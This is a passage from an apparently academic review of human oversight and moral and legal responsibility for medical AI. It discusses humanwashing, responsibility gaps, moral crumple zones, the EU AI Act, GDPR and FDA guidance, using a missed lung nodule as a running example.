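But leadership is hard to observe. The radiologist who signed the report on the missed nodule formally led, since nothing happened without the signature, but the software supplied the finding, the wording and the starting point. The six questions can show this split, which a single verdict on who led would hide. Patil and colleagues' third type, the hybrid, also depends less on who leads than on how closely people and AI work together, so a doctor could lead one. The term "hybrid intelligence" is ambiguous too. Patil and colleagues use it for a creative partnership, while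 for Baum and Laux it can describe a clinician whose instincts a warning system has gradually reshaped.

### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the word "loop" is part of the problem. They coin the title of their paper, *Humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company uses environmental language to make a product look cleaner than it is. In humanwashing, a developer, vendor or commentator mentions a human in the loop to make a system seem safe, without saying what the human does.

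Wilson and colleagues start from the engineering sense of "loop". They say that decision systems lack the return path of a control loop, because the information comes from many sources and the decision doesn't normally go back to each of them.

Wilson and colleagues add that in everyday English, a person kept "in the loop" receives information but usually doesn't have to act. If a hospital says that doctors are in the loop, a patient may think the doctors make the decision when they only receive a copy of it. Wilson and colleagues also complain that placing people in, on or near a loop reduces a many-sided relationship to a position on one line, so they reject attempts to save the metaphor by putting the computer in the loop instead of the human.

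Organisations also have a motive to use the phrase. Some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, so adding a nominal human may exempt a system from them. Wilson and colleagues cite researcher Ben Green's argument that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms by making them look supervised.

A precise definition resolves several of these complaints. It can specify whether the person approves the decision or is only told about it, which removes the confusion between control and information. It can also distinguish people who train a model from people who check its outputs, as Wilson and colleagues want everyone to do. The six questions cover much of what a single line leaves out.

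Wilson and colleagues' objection about the missing return path doesn't undermine Baum and Laux's definitions, which depend on what happens without the human and work equally well whether or not there is a loop. The objection also fits a single diagnosis much better than continuing treatment, which can have a return path, as when a new glucose reading guides the next insulin dose.

However, meeting a definition does not show that the human makes a difference. In the worked example, the careful reviewer and the careless one both meet the definition of human-in-the-loop, and the hospital could truthfully say that a radiologist approves every report. A precise claim may even reassure people more than a vague one. Like Crootof and colleagues, Baum and Laux count even a rubber-stamper as in the loop, but they regard oversight as a separate job, which a rubber-stamper does not do because it requires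 preparation and a real ability to intervene. One person can do both jobs, but people who help to run a process are poorly placed to criticise it, so Baum and Laux suggest that someone with no part in the approvals should review the overall pattern.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a human's input counts. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a machine could ask a person many questions and then ignore the answers, or even invert them. Proving that no simpler process would give the same results requires a deep analysis of the system, and a few examples are not enough.

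Wilson and colleagues therefore ask whether the human takes part in training or in decisions and, if in decisions, what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. If there is no evident effect, they think humanwashing is likely. These are sensible questions to ask a vendor, and the hospital in the worked example could gather the evidence by mixing X-rays with known missed disease into the reader's list and counting how many the reader finds. But the questions need to specify which effect is meant. A doctor who explains a result and listens to the patient may do something worthwhile without ever changing the result, though it would be humanwashing to present that doctor as a check on errors.

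### People who only appear to decide

Humanwashing misleads by exaggerating what a real person does. It conflates two questions that Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) separate in *Strange Loops*: whether a human has meaningful influence over a case, and whether a human appears to. The possible answers combine to give four types of system.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
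|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk announces a decision that no clerk can change |
| **No person appears to decide** | Faux automation: staff secretly do work that a company credits to its machine | Full automation: everyone knows that software alone decides |

A skeuomorph is a feature that survives as decoration after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The clerk in the table is a human example. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a driver who tries to register a car and learns that the insurance card must be on paper. The clerk looks sympathetic, so the driver may think a good argument would help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. A hospital receptionist who explains that software has given a patient low priority for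 a scan could be in the same position.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' medical example of faux automation is Theranos. The company claimed its machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, but the machines didn't work, and technicians secretly ran the tests on ordinary laboratory equipment. A milder case would be staff reading people's conversations with a symptom chatbot. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worry that people who think they are talking only to a machine may disclose things they would never tell a person.

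Both mismatches make decisions harder to challenge. Patients who appeal to a powerless receptionist waste their effort, and those who blame an algorithm for a hidden worker's mistake complain about the wrong thing. The public also loses the chance to debate whether it wants a task automated, because it can't tell whether the task already is.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that it can sometimes be acceptable to put a human face on an automated process. For instance, many people think a person should deliver a grave prognosis, even if an automated system produced it. That seems right, provided the patient also knows who or what made the prediction and whom to ask for a review.

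None of the six questions covers how the system appears to patients, so a hospital could answer all six honestly in its procurement files and still mislead patients. In the third phase of the Utah pilot, a routine renewal carries a physician's name although a physician has probably not read it, which makes the name close to skeuomorphic. Patients can still ask for a human at any point, which gives them more recourse than the driver had with the clerk, but they have little reason to ask if they believe a physician has already checked the renewal.

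The radiologist who skims 200 drafts in an afternoon doesn't fit the table neatly, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out differences of degree. Unlike the clerk, the radiologist has the authority to change any report, but not the time to use it properly. Chen, Amrollahi and Yue (2025), in *Reconceptualising Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "phantom accountability" for a related problem, in which people keep formal responsibility for algorithmic decisions they can't understand or control. A patient who reads the radiologist's name at the bottom of the report will assume that the radiologist could understand and control the algorithm's decisions.

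## Who is morally responsible under each arrangement?

The two usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible for a harm are control and knowledge, and a patient assumes the radiologist met both. The control condition concerns the person's power to influence the outcome. Giubilini's *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) explains that the knowledge condition covers both what the person knew and what others could reasonably expect them to know. If only actual knowledge counted, a radiologist could escape blame by never opening the images.

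Being in the loop does not guarantee either condition. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that someone can be in the loop without being able to influence the system or understand it, which is one reason some writers ask for meaningful human control instead. Both conditions also come in degrees. A radiologist who has ten minutes to read a scan has more control over the report than one who has only one minute, and so has less excuse for an error in it.

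### One missed nodule, three arrangements

Suppose the 61-year-old woman's hospital could have handled her chest scan in any of three ways, and that the nine-millimetre nodule goes unreported each time.

In the original case, the radiologist has formal control because the report needs a signature. The nodule is visible on the images, so someone who studied them could have found it. If the radiologist had enough time and chose to skim, both conditions hold and blame is fair. The term "human-in-the-loop" implies that approving a decision makes it one's own, so responsibility stays with the clinician who signs. Most legal experts take a similar view of a radiologist who confirms an AI's suggestion, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). But the moral assumption holds only if the radiologist could in practice have reached a different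 answer. It fails if the schedule left no time to look, or if the nodule was so faint that most careful readers would have missed it.

Suppose the software sends out normal reports after an hour unless a supervising radiologist recalls them, and the hospital expects the supervisor to open one report in ten. If the supervisor opened the woman's report, looked at the scan and let the report go out, the case is much like the first. If the supervisor never opened it, they could have recalled it but had no reason to think they should. People deserve blame for failing to act only if they had a duty to act and a fair chance to see that action was needed.

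Responsibility then moves towards the people who decided to release reports without a reader, set the software's confidence threshold and chose to check one report in ten. They couldn't know whose scans the software would wrongly clear, but they could know roughly how many. If testing showed that it wrongly clears two scans in every thousand, and the hospital gives it 20,000 scans a year, they should expect about 40 errors of this kind annually. Accepting this may be reasonable if radiologists would have missed 60, but they still have to defend that choice, and they can't say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The supervisor keeps some responsibility too, for instance if they notice that the software often misses nodules near the heart and tell nobody.

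In the third version, the radiologist sees a faint spot and asks a conversational AI about it. The AI compares the spot with an earlier scan, answers that it is probably a blood vessel seen end-on, and explains why. The radiologist is convinced and leaves the spot out of the report. If a colleague had carelessly given this advice, the radiologist would deserve less blame for trusting it, and the colleague would deserve some for giving it. An AI's advice can also partly excuse the radiologist, but the AI can't take on any of the blame. Giubilini cites the philosopher Anna Strasser's point that when people use AI as a tool, a reduction in the user's responsibility doesn't justify assigning the rest to the tool.

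Calling the arrangement "collaboration" makes responsibility seem shared between the clinician and the AI, although only the clinician can be held to account. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) warns that people who use chatbots that simulate attentiveness begin to attribute moral responsibility to them. A radiologist who thinks this way may feel that half of the decision belonged to the AI, which leaves nobody accountable for that half unless the developer or the hospital is.

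### The responsibility gap

The concern that no one may be responsible for harm caused by a machine is older than most of today's medical AI. The operator of an ordinary machine is usually responsible for harm if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this division doesn't work for machines that learn. Such a machine can change its own rules while in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and the machine can't be responsible in their place. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible for the harm they cause.

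Giubilini recounts one of Matthias's examples, a system for diagnosing lung cancer that misses as few cancers as possible but raises more false alarms. Patients who get false alarms may suffer anxiety, expense and the side effects of unnecessary treatment. Matthias held that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for this. But the example is weak, because somebody chose to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cancers. The designers could foresee the harm and can be asked to justify it. They couldn't foresee which patients would suffer it, but neither can the designers of any imperfect blood test.

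Matthias's argument also doesn't fit every medical system. Developers often freeze a model before release, so it stops learning until they update it. More recent versions of the argument rely on opacity, meaning that neither doctors nor developers can reasonably be expected to know how a system reached a particular diagnosis.

A harder case for anyone who denies the responsibility gap is a frozen model that performs very well on 50,000 test scans, then clears a scan with a three-centimetre tumour that any trainee would have seen. The developers tested the model properly. The hospital had good evidence that it was more accurate than the radiologists there, and no radiologist was supposed to read the scans it cleared. Most people would call the error inexcusable if a radiologist had looked at the scan and missed the tumour, but in this case nobody has done anything inexcusable.

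Some philosophers still deny that there is a gap. According to Giubilini, Daniel Tigard argues that people who choose to use an opaque tool help cause the result, and should have considered the tool's opacity when choosing it. Human decisions can be opaque too, for example when a doctor has an unconscious bias, but people still hold doctors responsible. Bleher and Braun (2022) report in *Diffused responsibility* that critics of the gap also draw a comparison with pet owners, who answer for harm their animals do even if they could neither foresee nor directly control it.

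Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reply that such arguments can't simply assume that a doctor who meets the usual standard of care has acted well in relying on the software, or that the opacity of human judgement is harmless. Causing a harm is also not enough to make someone morally responsible for it, and in medicine many people usually contribute to it. The comparison with pets has a similar weakness, because it mainly shows that owners should pay for the damage. People can think a careful owner must pay without thinking the owner deserves blame.

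### What doctors owe when they are not to blame

Giubilini argues that the dispute over whether the gap exists is really about humans, because people can't say whether AI removes a doctor's responsibility until they have said what that responsibility was. The paper doesn't try to settle the dispute. It separates the parts of responsibility using a distinction from the philosopher David Shoemaker. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects their character or values in a way that warrants praise or blame. Someone is answerable or accountable if they owe others an explanation, and accountability in Shoemaker's sense can also bring blame or punishment.

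A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame, as a well-known example from Bernard Williams shows. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He doesn't deserve blame, but it still seems right for him to apologise to the family and explain what happened. Maximilian Kiener argues that causing the death and having an obligation to guard against hitting people are together enough to make the driver answerable. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect behind it has also caused damage, but Kiener thinks this person owes no explanation because they had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

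Doctors are more like the lorry driver. They have a professional obligation to protect patients from harm, and a doctor who chooses to rely on software that turns out to be wrong helps to cause the harm. The radiologist would therefore owe the woman an explanation even if nobody could have expected them to find the nodule. A satisfactory explanation might be that the software finds more nodules than radiologists do without it. If this is the kind of responsibility that matters, AI leaves no gap in responsibility, because the doctor can still answer for using it.

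Those who still see a gap must think doctors owe patients something more. Giubilini suggests this could be a guaranteed minimum chance of a correct diagnosis, or more time and resources for each patient. Much of that obligation would fall on the health system, since individual doctors don't set their own budgets.

Große (2026), in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, applies this reasoning to an AI stethoscope that detects diseased heart valves. If the software misclassifies a murmur, the doctor must be able to justify using it by pointing to its tested reliability, but the error doesn't reveal a flaw in the doctor's character. A supervising cardiologist had told Große, a medical student, that hers might be among the last generations of students to learn to listen to hearts properly. If medical schools neglect this skill because software can do the job, Große thinks they must answer for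 the resulting risks.

Giubilini's approach explains well what the radiologist owes the woman, but it is less satisfying for the three-centimetre tumour. The hospital can explain why it trusted the software, but perhaps not why the software missed something so obvious. One can reply that medicine has always had harms for which nobody was to blame, and that such accidents don't create a responsibility gap. That seems right if good testing could not have revealed the problem, but a hospital should have to show this, because an investigation may find that somebody skipped a test.

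Giubilini discusses only cases in which a human makes the final decision, and says that applying the argument to fully automated systems needs further analysis. If software released the woman's report without a human reader, no doctor would have chosen to accept its answer, so the explanation would have to come from the institution that let the software release reports.

### Keeping shared responsibility attributable

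Bleher and Braun worry more about having too many candidates for responsibility. Their main example is a "digital tumour board". At a human tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The digital version is a model trained on physicians' past decisions. It scores the possible treatments for a patient with breast cancer and lists similar earlier cases.

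In one of Bleher and Braun's examples, a model recommends surgery for a patient whose health makes surgery risky. The clinician disagrees but follows the recommendation because the model has always been right before, and the patient suffers serious harm. The clinician, the hospital and the developers all contributed to the harm. In another example, the software runs correctly and its users interpret its output sensibly, but some patients get worse treatment because the historical data are biased.

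They call this "diffusion of responsibility", a situation in which people could reasonably hold several parties responsible. The term comes from social psychology, where it helps to explain the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help. Something similar could happen before any harm occurs. A vendor may expect the hospital to test a model on frail patients, the hospital may expect clinicians to notice if the model gives bad advice for these patients, and the clinicians may assume that the vendor tested it.

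Bleher and Braun see a responsibility gap as the avoidable result of managing the diffusion of responsibility badly. They recommend building in ways to monitor and control the system, involving patients and clinicians in its design and in decisions about who is responsible, and preparing for errors. That preparation includes clear standards, a complaints process and support for patients and clinicians, and could include sharing the cost of compensation. They also recommend revising the division of responsibility as the technology and its use change.

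This is sensible but too general to show who should answer for the surgery. A hospital could be more specific by naming someone in advance for each way the system might fail. The head of oncology might answer for which patients the model may assess, a data analyst for checking whether it works equally well for older patients, the vendor for reporting known errors, and the treating clinician for whether a recommendation suits the patient. The clinician would then be fairly clearly responsible for the surgery, because they knew about the risk, disagreed with the model and were free to choose another treatment, which meets both conditions. In the case of the biased data, the analyst would have to explain why the check didn't find the problem. If the hospital never assigned anyone to check, its managers would have to explain why.

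### When is it fair to blame the reviewing clinician?

If nobody has divided up responsibility in advance, blame easily falls on the last person to handle the case. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage of them, to show how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

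Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, applies the term to clinicians who bear responsibility for failures that began in a system's design, its deployment or an institution's decisions. Kimani also cites an earlier study by Elish and Tim Hwang of court cases about aircraft autopilots, in which accountability still centred on the nearest human even as people and machines came to share control.

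Trying to avoid a responsibility gap, where nobody answers for a harm, can create a moral crumple zone, where the wrong person does. For example, a hospital may require a clinician's signature so that it has someone to hold responsible, but the signature gives the clinician no extra time or information. The requirement puts the clinician's name on record but does little to prevent the harm.

Someone in a moral crumple zone may still be at fault. The crew of Air France flight 447 stalled the aircraft, even if the automation had left them badly placed to fly it. Whether blame is fair depends on what the person could have done in the circumstances.

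A radiologist who has to sign 200 drafts in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each. Looking once at every image in a 300-image chest CT would mean viewing about four a second. At that pace, the radiologist has little control over whether they notice a small nodule, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. It may be fair to ask why they accepted the pace and whether they told anyone it was unsafe. If they did and a manager ignored them, the manager deserves much of the blame. A radiologist who had enough time but rushed to leave early does not have this excuse.

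The hospital can partly test this by putting the same scan and draft into ten other radiologists' normal lists, without telling them which case is the test. If nine find the nodule, the radiologist who missed it has something to explain, but if nine miss it, the problem probably lies with the schedule, the draft or the difficulty of the scan. The ten radiologists mustn't know about the later tumour, because a nodule is much easier to see when one knows where to look.

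Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer also depends on what they knew about the software. If the vendor knew that it often missed nodules beside blood vessels and didn't tell the hospital, nobody could expect the radiologist to take special care there. *Don’t blame me* (2026) argues that people who oversee AI to prevent ethically bad outcomes need help to understand the decision and the system's limitations, and a real chance to prevent harm. Knowledge and control may matter less for people whose only job is to improve the system's performance. Even then, someone should tell them clearly what they are responsible for, so that they don't become scapegoats.

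Blaming someone else doesn't always make the reviewer less blameworthy, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. If a manager cuts the time for reading each scan to an unsafe level, and a radiologist doesn't use even that much time, both can be fully to blame for what they did.

### Where researchers and clinicians place responsibility

Researchers who discuss accountability often say that the clinician remains responsible. In Strong and colleagues' review, 27 of the 140 studies discussed the ethics of accountability, and 13 papers took this position. Two noted that influence over decisions had spread to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design workflows. The review calls the result a "responsibility-control mismatch". These counts don't establish that the researchers are right.

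Some papers justified leaving responsibility with clinicians by pointing to AI's current limits in reliability and explainability. That reasoning weakens as the systems improve, and it doesn't show that clinicians can catch the errors that remain. Only six papers proposed measures such as recording when and how AI influenced a decision. Without such a record, it is hard to work out afterwards what a clinician knew or could have changed.

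Clinicians often accept responsibility but feel uneasy about it. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, held between March and June 2026. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor and can't be delegated to AI. The trainees didn't think a doctor could justify a decision by saying a language model had recommended it. But seven worried that AI support could make doctors feel less responsible or lead them to hand over decisions. One thought responsibility could be truly shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal responsibility for its system's answers.

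The trainees' acceptance of responsibility fits how they used AI. They mostly used freely available apps on their own devices, and several described forming their own view before asking the AI to check it, so they controlled whether to use it, what to ask and what to do with the answer. A radiologist whose hospital sends every scan through a particular program has much less choice. The trainees' knowledge was less secure, because many worked without a senior colleague nearby, and three admitted that AI answers had strongly influenced them or nearly had.

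The 22 health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) worried about being blamed unfairly. A psychiatrist expected to be liable for following bad AI advice as the "clinician of record", but didn't know whether the hospital or the software company would also be liable. A cardiologist expected to face questions after overruling an AI that turned out to be right, and to be held responsible anyway if the AI was wrong.

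An intensive-care nurse described having knowledge without control. The nurse would find it hard to object if a doctor gave an order based on AI advice that the nurse thought was wrong. "Nurses carry risk but not authority," the nurse said. A pharmacist described a case in which knowledge and control belong to different people. A doctor prescribes a drug that an AI suggested, and the patient has a reaction that a pharmacist could have predicted from the full medication history, but nobody asked a pharmacist. Looking only at the doctor would miss the hospital's failure to involve the pharmacist.

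Several interviewees in Jordan wanted developers, institutions and clinicians to have separate, clearly defined responsibilities, with protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on a validated system. Many interviewees were imagining future systems, so their answers are better evidence of their fears than of how hospitals assign blame.

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients wanted an identifiable person to be accountable, and one said that "there has to be a physician behind it". The physicians agreed that they were responsible, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems are designed or how they work. A hospital could meet both concerns by giving patients one doctor to speak to while making clear to staff, and to patients who ask, that this doctor isn't responsible for everything.

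### Hasn't medicine always shared responsibility?

One could object that none of this is new, since doctors have long relied on work they can't check. A surgeon removes a tumour because a pathologist has reported cancer, usually without examining the tissue under a microscope. A human tumour board can recommend the wrong treatment without any one member being to blame. If it is reasonable to trust a pathologist, it could also be reasonable to trust software with a better record.

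The usual reply is that members of a team can explain their part. After a wrong diagnosis, the pathologist can look at the slide again and say which cells seemed cancerous and why. This helps the surgeon understand the error and decide how much to trust the pathologist next time, and it gives the patient someone to question. Team members also show signs of doubt before harm occurs. A surgeon in the Jordanian study said that one can usually detect a junior doctor's error from a missed question or examination, or from uncertainty in the doctor's voice, whereas AI may give a wrong answer with confidence. Seventeen of the study's 22 interviewees raised the problem of confident errors.

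The reply is only partly convincing, because human explanations aren't always good. Bleher and Braun discuss Alex London's argument that doctors' decisions rest on experience, association and evidence, and aren't necessarily more explainable than a machine's. London would put proof that a system works ahead of an explanation of how it works. Current language models can also explain their answers, sometimes very clearly. So the ability to give reasons can't be the only difference. A pathologist also has a duty to give them honestly, can apologise for the error, and may lose the right to practise if it was serious enough.

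The comparison with a team works better if the team includes the people who built and installed the software, but not the software itself. These people can explain what data they used, which errors they found in testing and why they chose a particular threshold. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) notes that an error can depend on the model, the input data, the local workflow, the interface and the degree of human oversight, which makes it hard to attribute to one source. But people make decisions about each of these factors, and a hospital can find out who made them.

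A surgeon's trust in a pathologist is reasonable partly because the laboratory checks its work and answers for mistakes. A radiologist can trust software in much the same way if the vendor and the hospital check it and answer for its mistakes. After the missed nodule, the woman could then meet the radiologist, the person who chose the software and someone from the vendor, and ask each about their part. If the vendor never agreed to answer such questions, the radiologist may have to explain an error in software they neither built nor chose.

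## What do law and professional rules make of the difference?

The woman whose nodule went unreported may deserve an explanation from the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor, but the law gives each different duties. Those duties depend on facts such as who made the software, whether a clinician could check it and whether anyone did, and seldom on whether the hospital calls its arrangement in the loop or on the loop.

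### Provider, deployer and clinician

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI that an independent body must assess before sale. The Act gives duties mainly to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. For the software that drafted the woman's report, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

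The radiologist is normally neither. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), a guide endorsed by national medical-device and AI authorities, warns against equating the Act's "deployer" with the "user" in medical-device law. A user is any health professional or layperson who uses a device. A doctor who runs a practice alone could be both deployer and user.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

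Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, such as a hospital. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. In practice the hospital will usually assign a clinician, because judging a medical output takes medical competence, but the hospital still has the duty to choose someone suitable.

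This division could help a radiologist who has 72 seconds for each scan. The Act doesn't mention time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but the radiologist could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to look at the images. The vendor also has to disclose known circumstances that affect accuracy, so if it knew that the software often missed nodules beside blood vessels, it would have to include this in the instructions.

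### Which arrangements does Article 14 permit?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses none of the three terms, but it permits both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements. A radiologist who approves each report can satisfy it if they can understand and reject the draft. A supervisor who monitors software that acts first can also satisfy it, because the article lets people "reverse" an output and requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context.

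The article's only rule requiring prior approval supports this reading. When certain systems identify a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required a doctor to confirm each diagnosis in the same way but did not.

Calling a system "human-AI collaboration" makes no difference to compliance, because the article covers what the overseer can do, not whether the AI resembles a partner. It is less clear whether a human-out-of-the-loop system complies. Software can probably release some results that nobody reads if staff can monitor and stop it, but a system that nobody could effectively oversee would not comply.

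AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions to approve. It defines human-on-the-loop as a person reviewing fully automated actions afterwards, and advises against this where the harm would be hard to reverse. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient takes it.

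That could work for a pump that proposes a few doses a day. But an automated pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and waiting for a doctor to approve each one would defeat its purpose. MDCG gives a contrasting example of a highly autonomous surgical device, which should not let a human intervene during critical parts of an operation if the interruption would endanger the patient.

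AESIA also suggests testing overseers with what it calls "forced error". The software is programmed to propose a wrong dose in a test environment, and the hospital checks whether the doctor notices. This would be better evidence of competence than a training certificate, although a doctor who knows about the test may be unusually careful.

### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. After a European Commission proposal in November 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. For systems that are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, the duties start on 2 December 2027.

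Besides a delay, the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe wanted the AI requirements to reach medical devices only through existing device law, to avoid parallel obligations (*AI Digital Health Newsletter*, 2026). Legislators rejected this, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will limit where device law already protects people at least as well. The regulation allows it to limit Article 14, so the rules on designing for oversight could become narrower for medical devices. It cannot limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people to oversee them.

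Systems put on the market before the starting date, such as a vendor's existing chest-scan software, are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals. A private hospital could keep using an exempt tool for much longer.

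For now, the Act requires providers and deployers to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Medical-device, data protection and negligence law also still apply.

### When adding a human removes a protection

A human's presence matters most directly in data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data.

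Suppose software rejects a patient's request for an urgent scan. If nobody reviews the rejection, Article 22 probably applies, since access to healthcare is significant. If a doctor considers the request and decides with the software's help, the decision is no longer solely automated and the patient loses the rights in Article 22. This makes sense if the doctor really considered the case, because the patient has already had the human consideration those rights were meant to secure.

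It makes much less sense if the doctor clicked "confirm" on 200 rejections in a row. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency calculated a score and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score.

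Even so, a patient may find it hard to prove that a reviewer approved the software's output without properly checking it, because the hospital has the records of how long the reviewer spent and how often they disagreed with the software, while the patient sees only a name. As critics of humanwashing have pointed out, this gives hospitals a legal reason to add a nominal human reviewer.

Under the AI Act, a vendor similarly can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a radiologist will sign every report. In draft guidelines from 2026, the Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that a human's participation doesn't change what the system is for. The high-risk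 rules themselves require human oversight, so providing it doesn't exempt a system from them.

### The American test of independent review

Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician could check its recommendations. Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device regulation in 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

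The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, which data they used and how well it performed. The output should also list relevant gaps, such as a missing test result. For example, a doctor who reads that a drug recommendation assumes normal kidney function, and that the patient's kidney test is missing, can check the patient's kidney function before prescribing.

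Tools for urgent decisions do not meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance is still unclear about which decisions count as time-critical. However, the FDA's paired examples show how small changes to a tool can change its regulatory status.

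| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| It turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis | It also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| It predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | It predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| It recommends a care pathway for long-term low back pain | It recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

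The software in the missed-nodule case analysed the scan, so it is a device even though a radiologist signed the report. Software that gives its recommendations directly to patients is also a device. The exemption therefore requires a human in the loop, but having one is not enough to qualify.

The condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, not what happens in a clinic. In one of its examples, the FDA assumes that the clinician will have enough time and training to understand the basis of the recommendation. A developer can meet the condition by providing an excellent explanation, even if a doctor with 40 patients to see never opens it. The FDA takes the pressure of an emergency into account, but a crowded schedule can make independent review just as unlikely.

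### Who pays when a clinician signs?

None of these rules determines who compensates an injured patient. If a clinician made or approved the decision, the patient's usual claim is for malpractice, a form of negligence. The court asks whether the clinician did what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. For the 61-year-old woman, the court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have found the nodule and whether earlier treatment would have improved her outcome. It would take the software's draft into account, but following the draft would not in itself be a defence.

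Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this standard can discourage doctors from using AI to improve care. If software correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, a doctor who gives the normal dose has followed accepted practice and will probably not be liable, even if the patient does worse. A doctor who follows the software risks liability if the patient is harmed. The legally safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. This could change if following good software becomes accepted practice, because doctors who ignored it would then be taking the legal risk.

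A doctor's signature can also help the manufacturer avoid liability. In many US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know. A vendor can also argue that its software only gave advice and that the radiologist should have caught the error. Vendors therefore have a financial reason to describe their products as human-in-the-loop.

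### Who pays when the software acts alone?

That argument is much weaker when an autonomous tool, such as the retinal screening software, gives a result that no clinician has interpreted. The clinic may still be negligent if its staff took poor photographs or ignored a referral, but no doctor misread the images, so a claim over a wrong result is more naturally made against the manufacturer.

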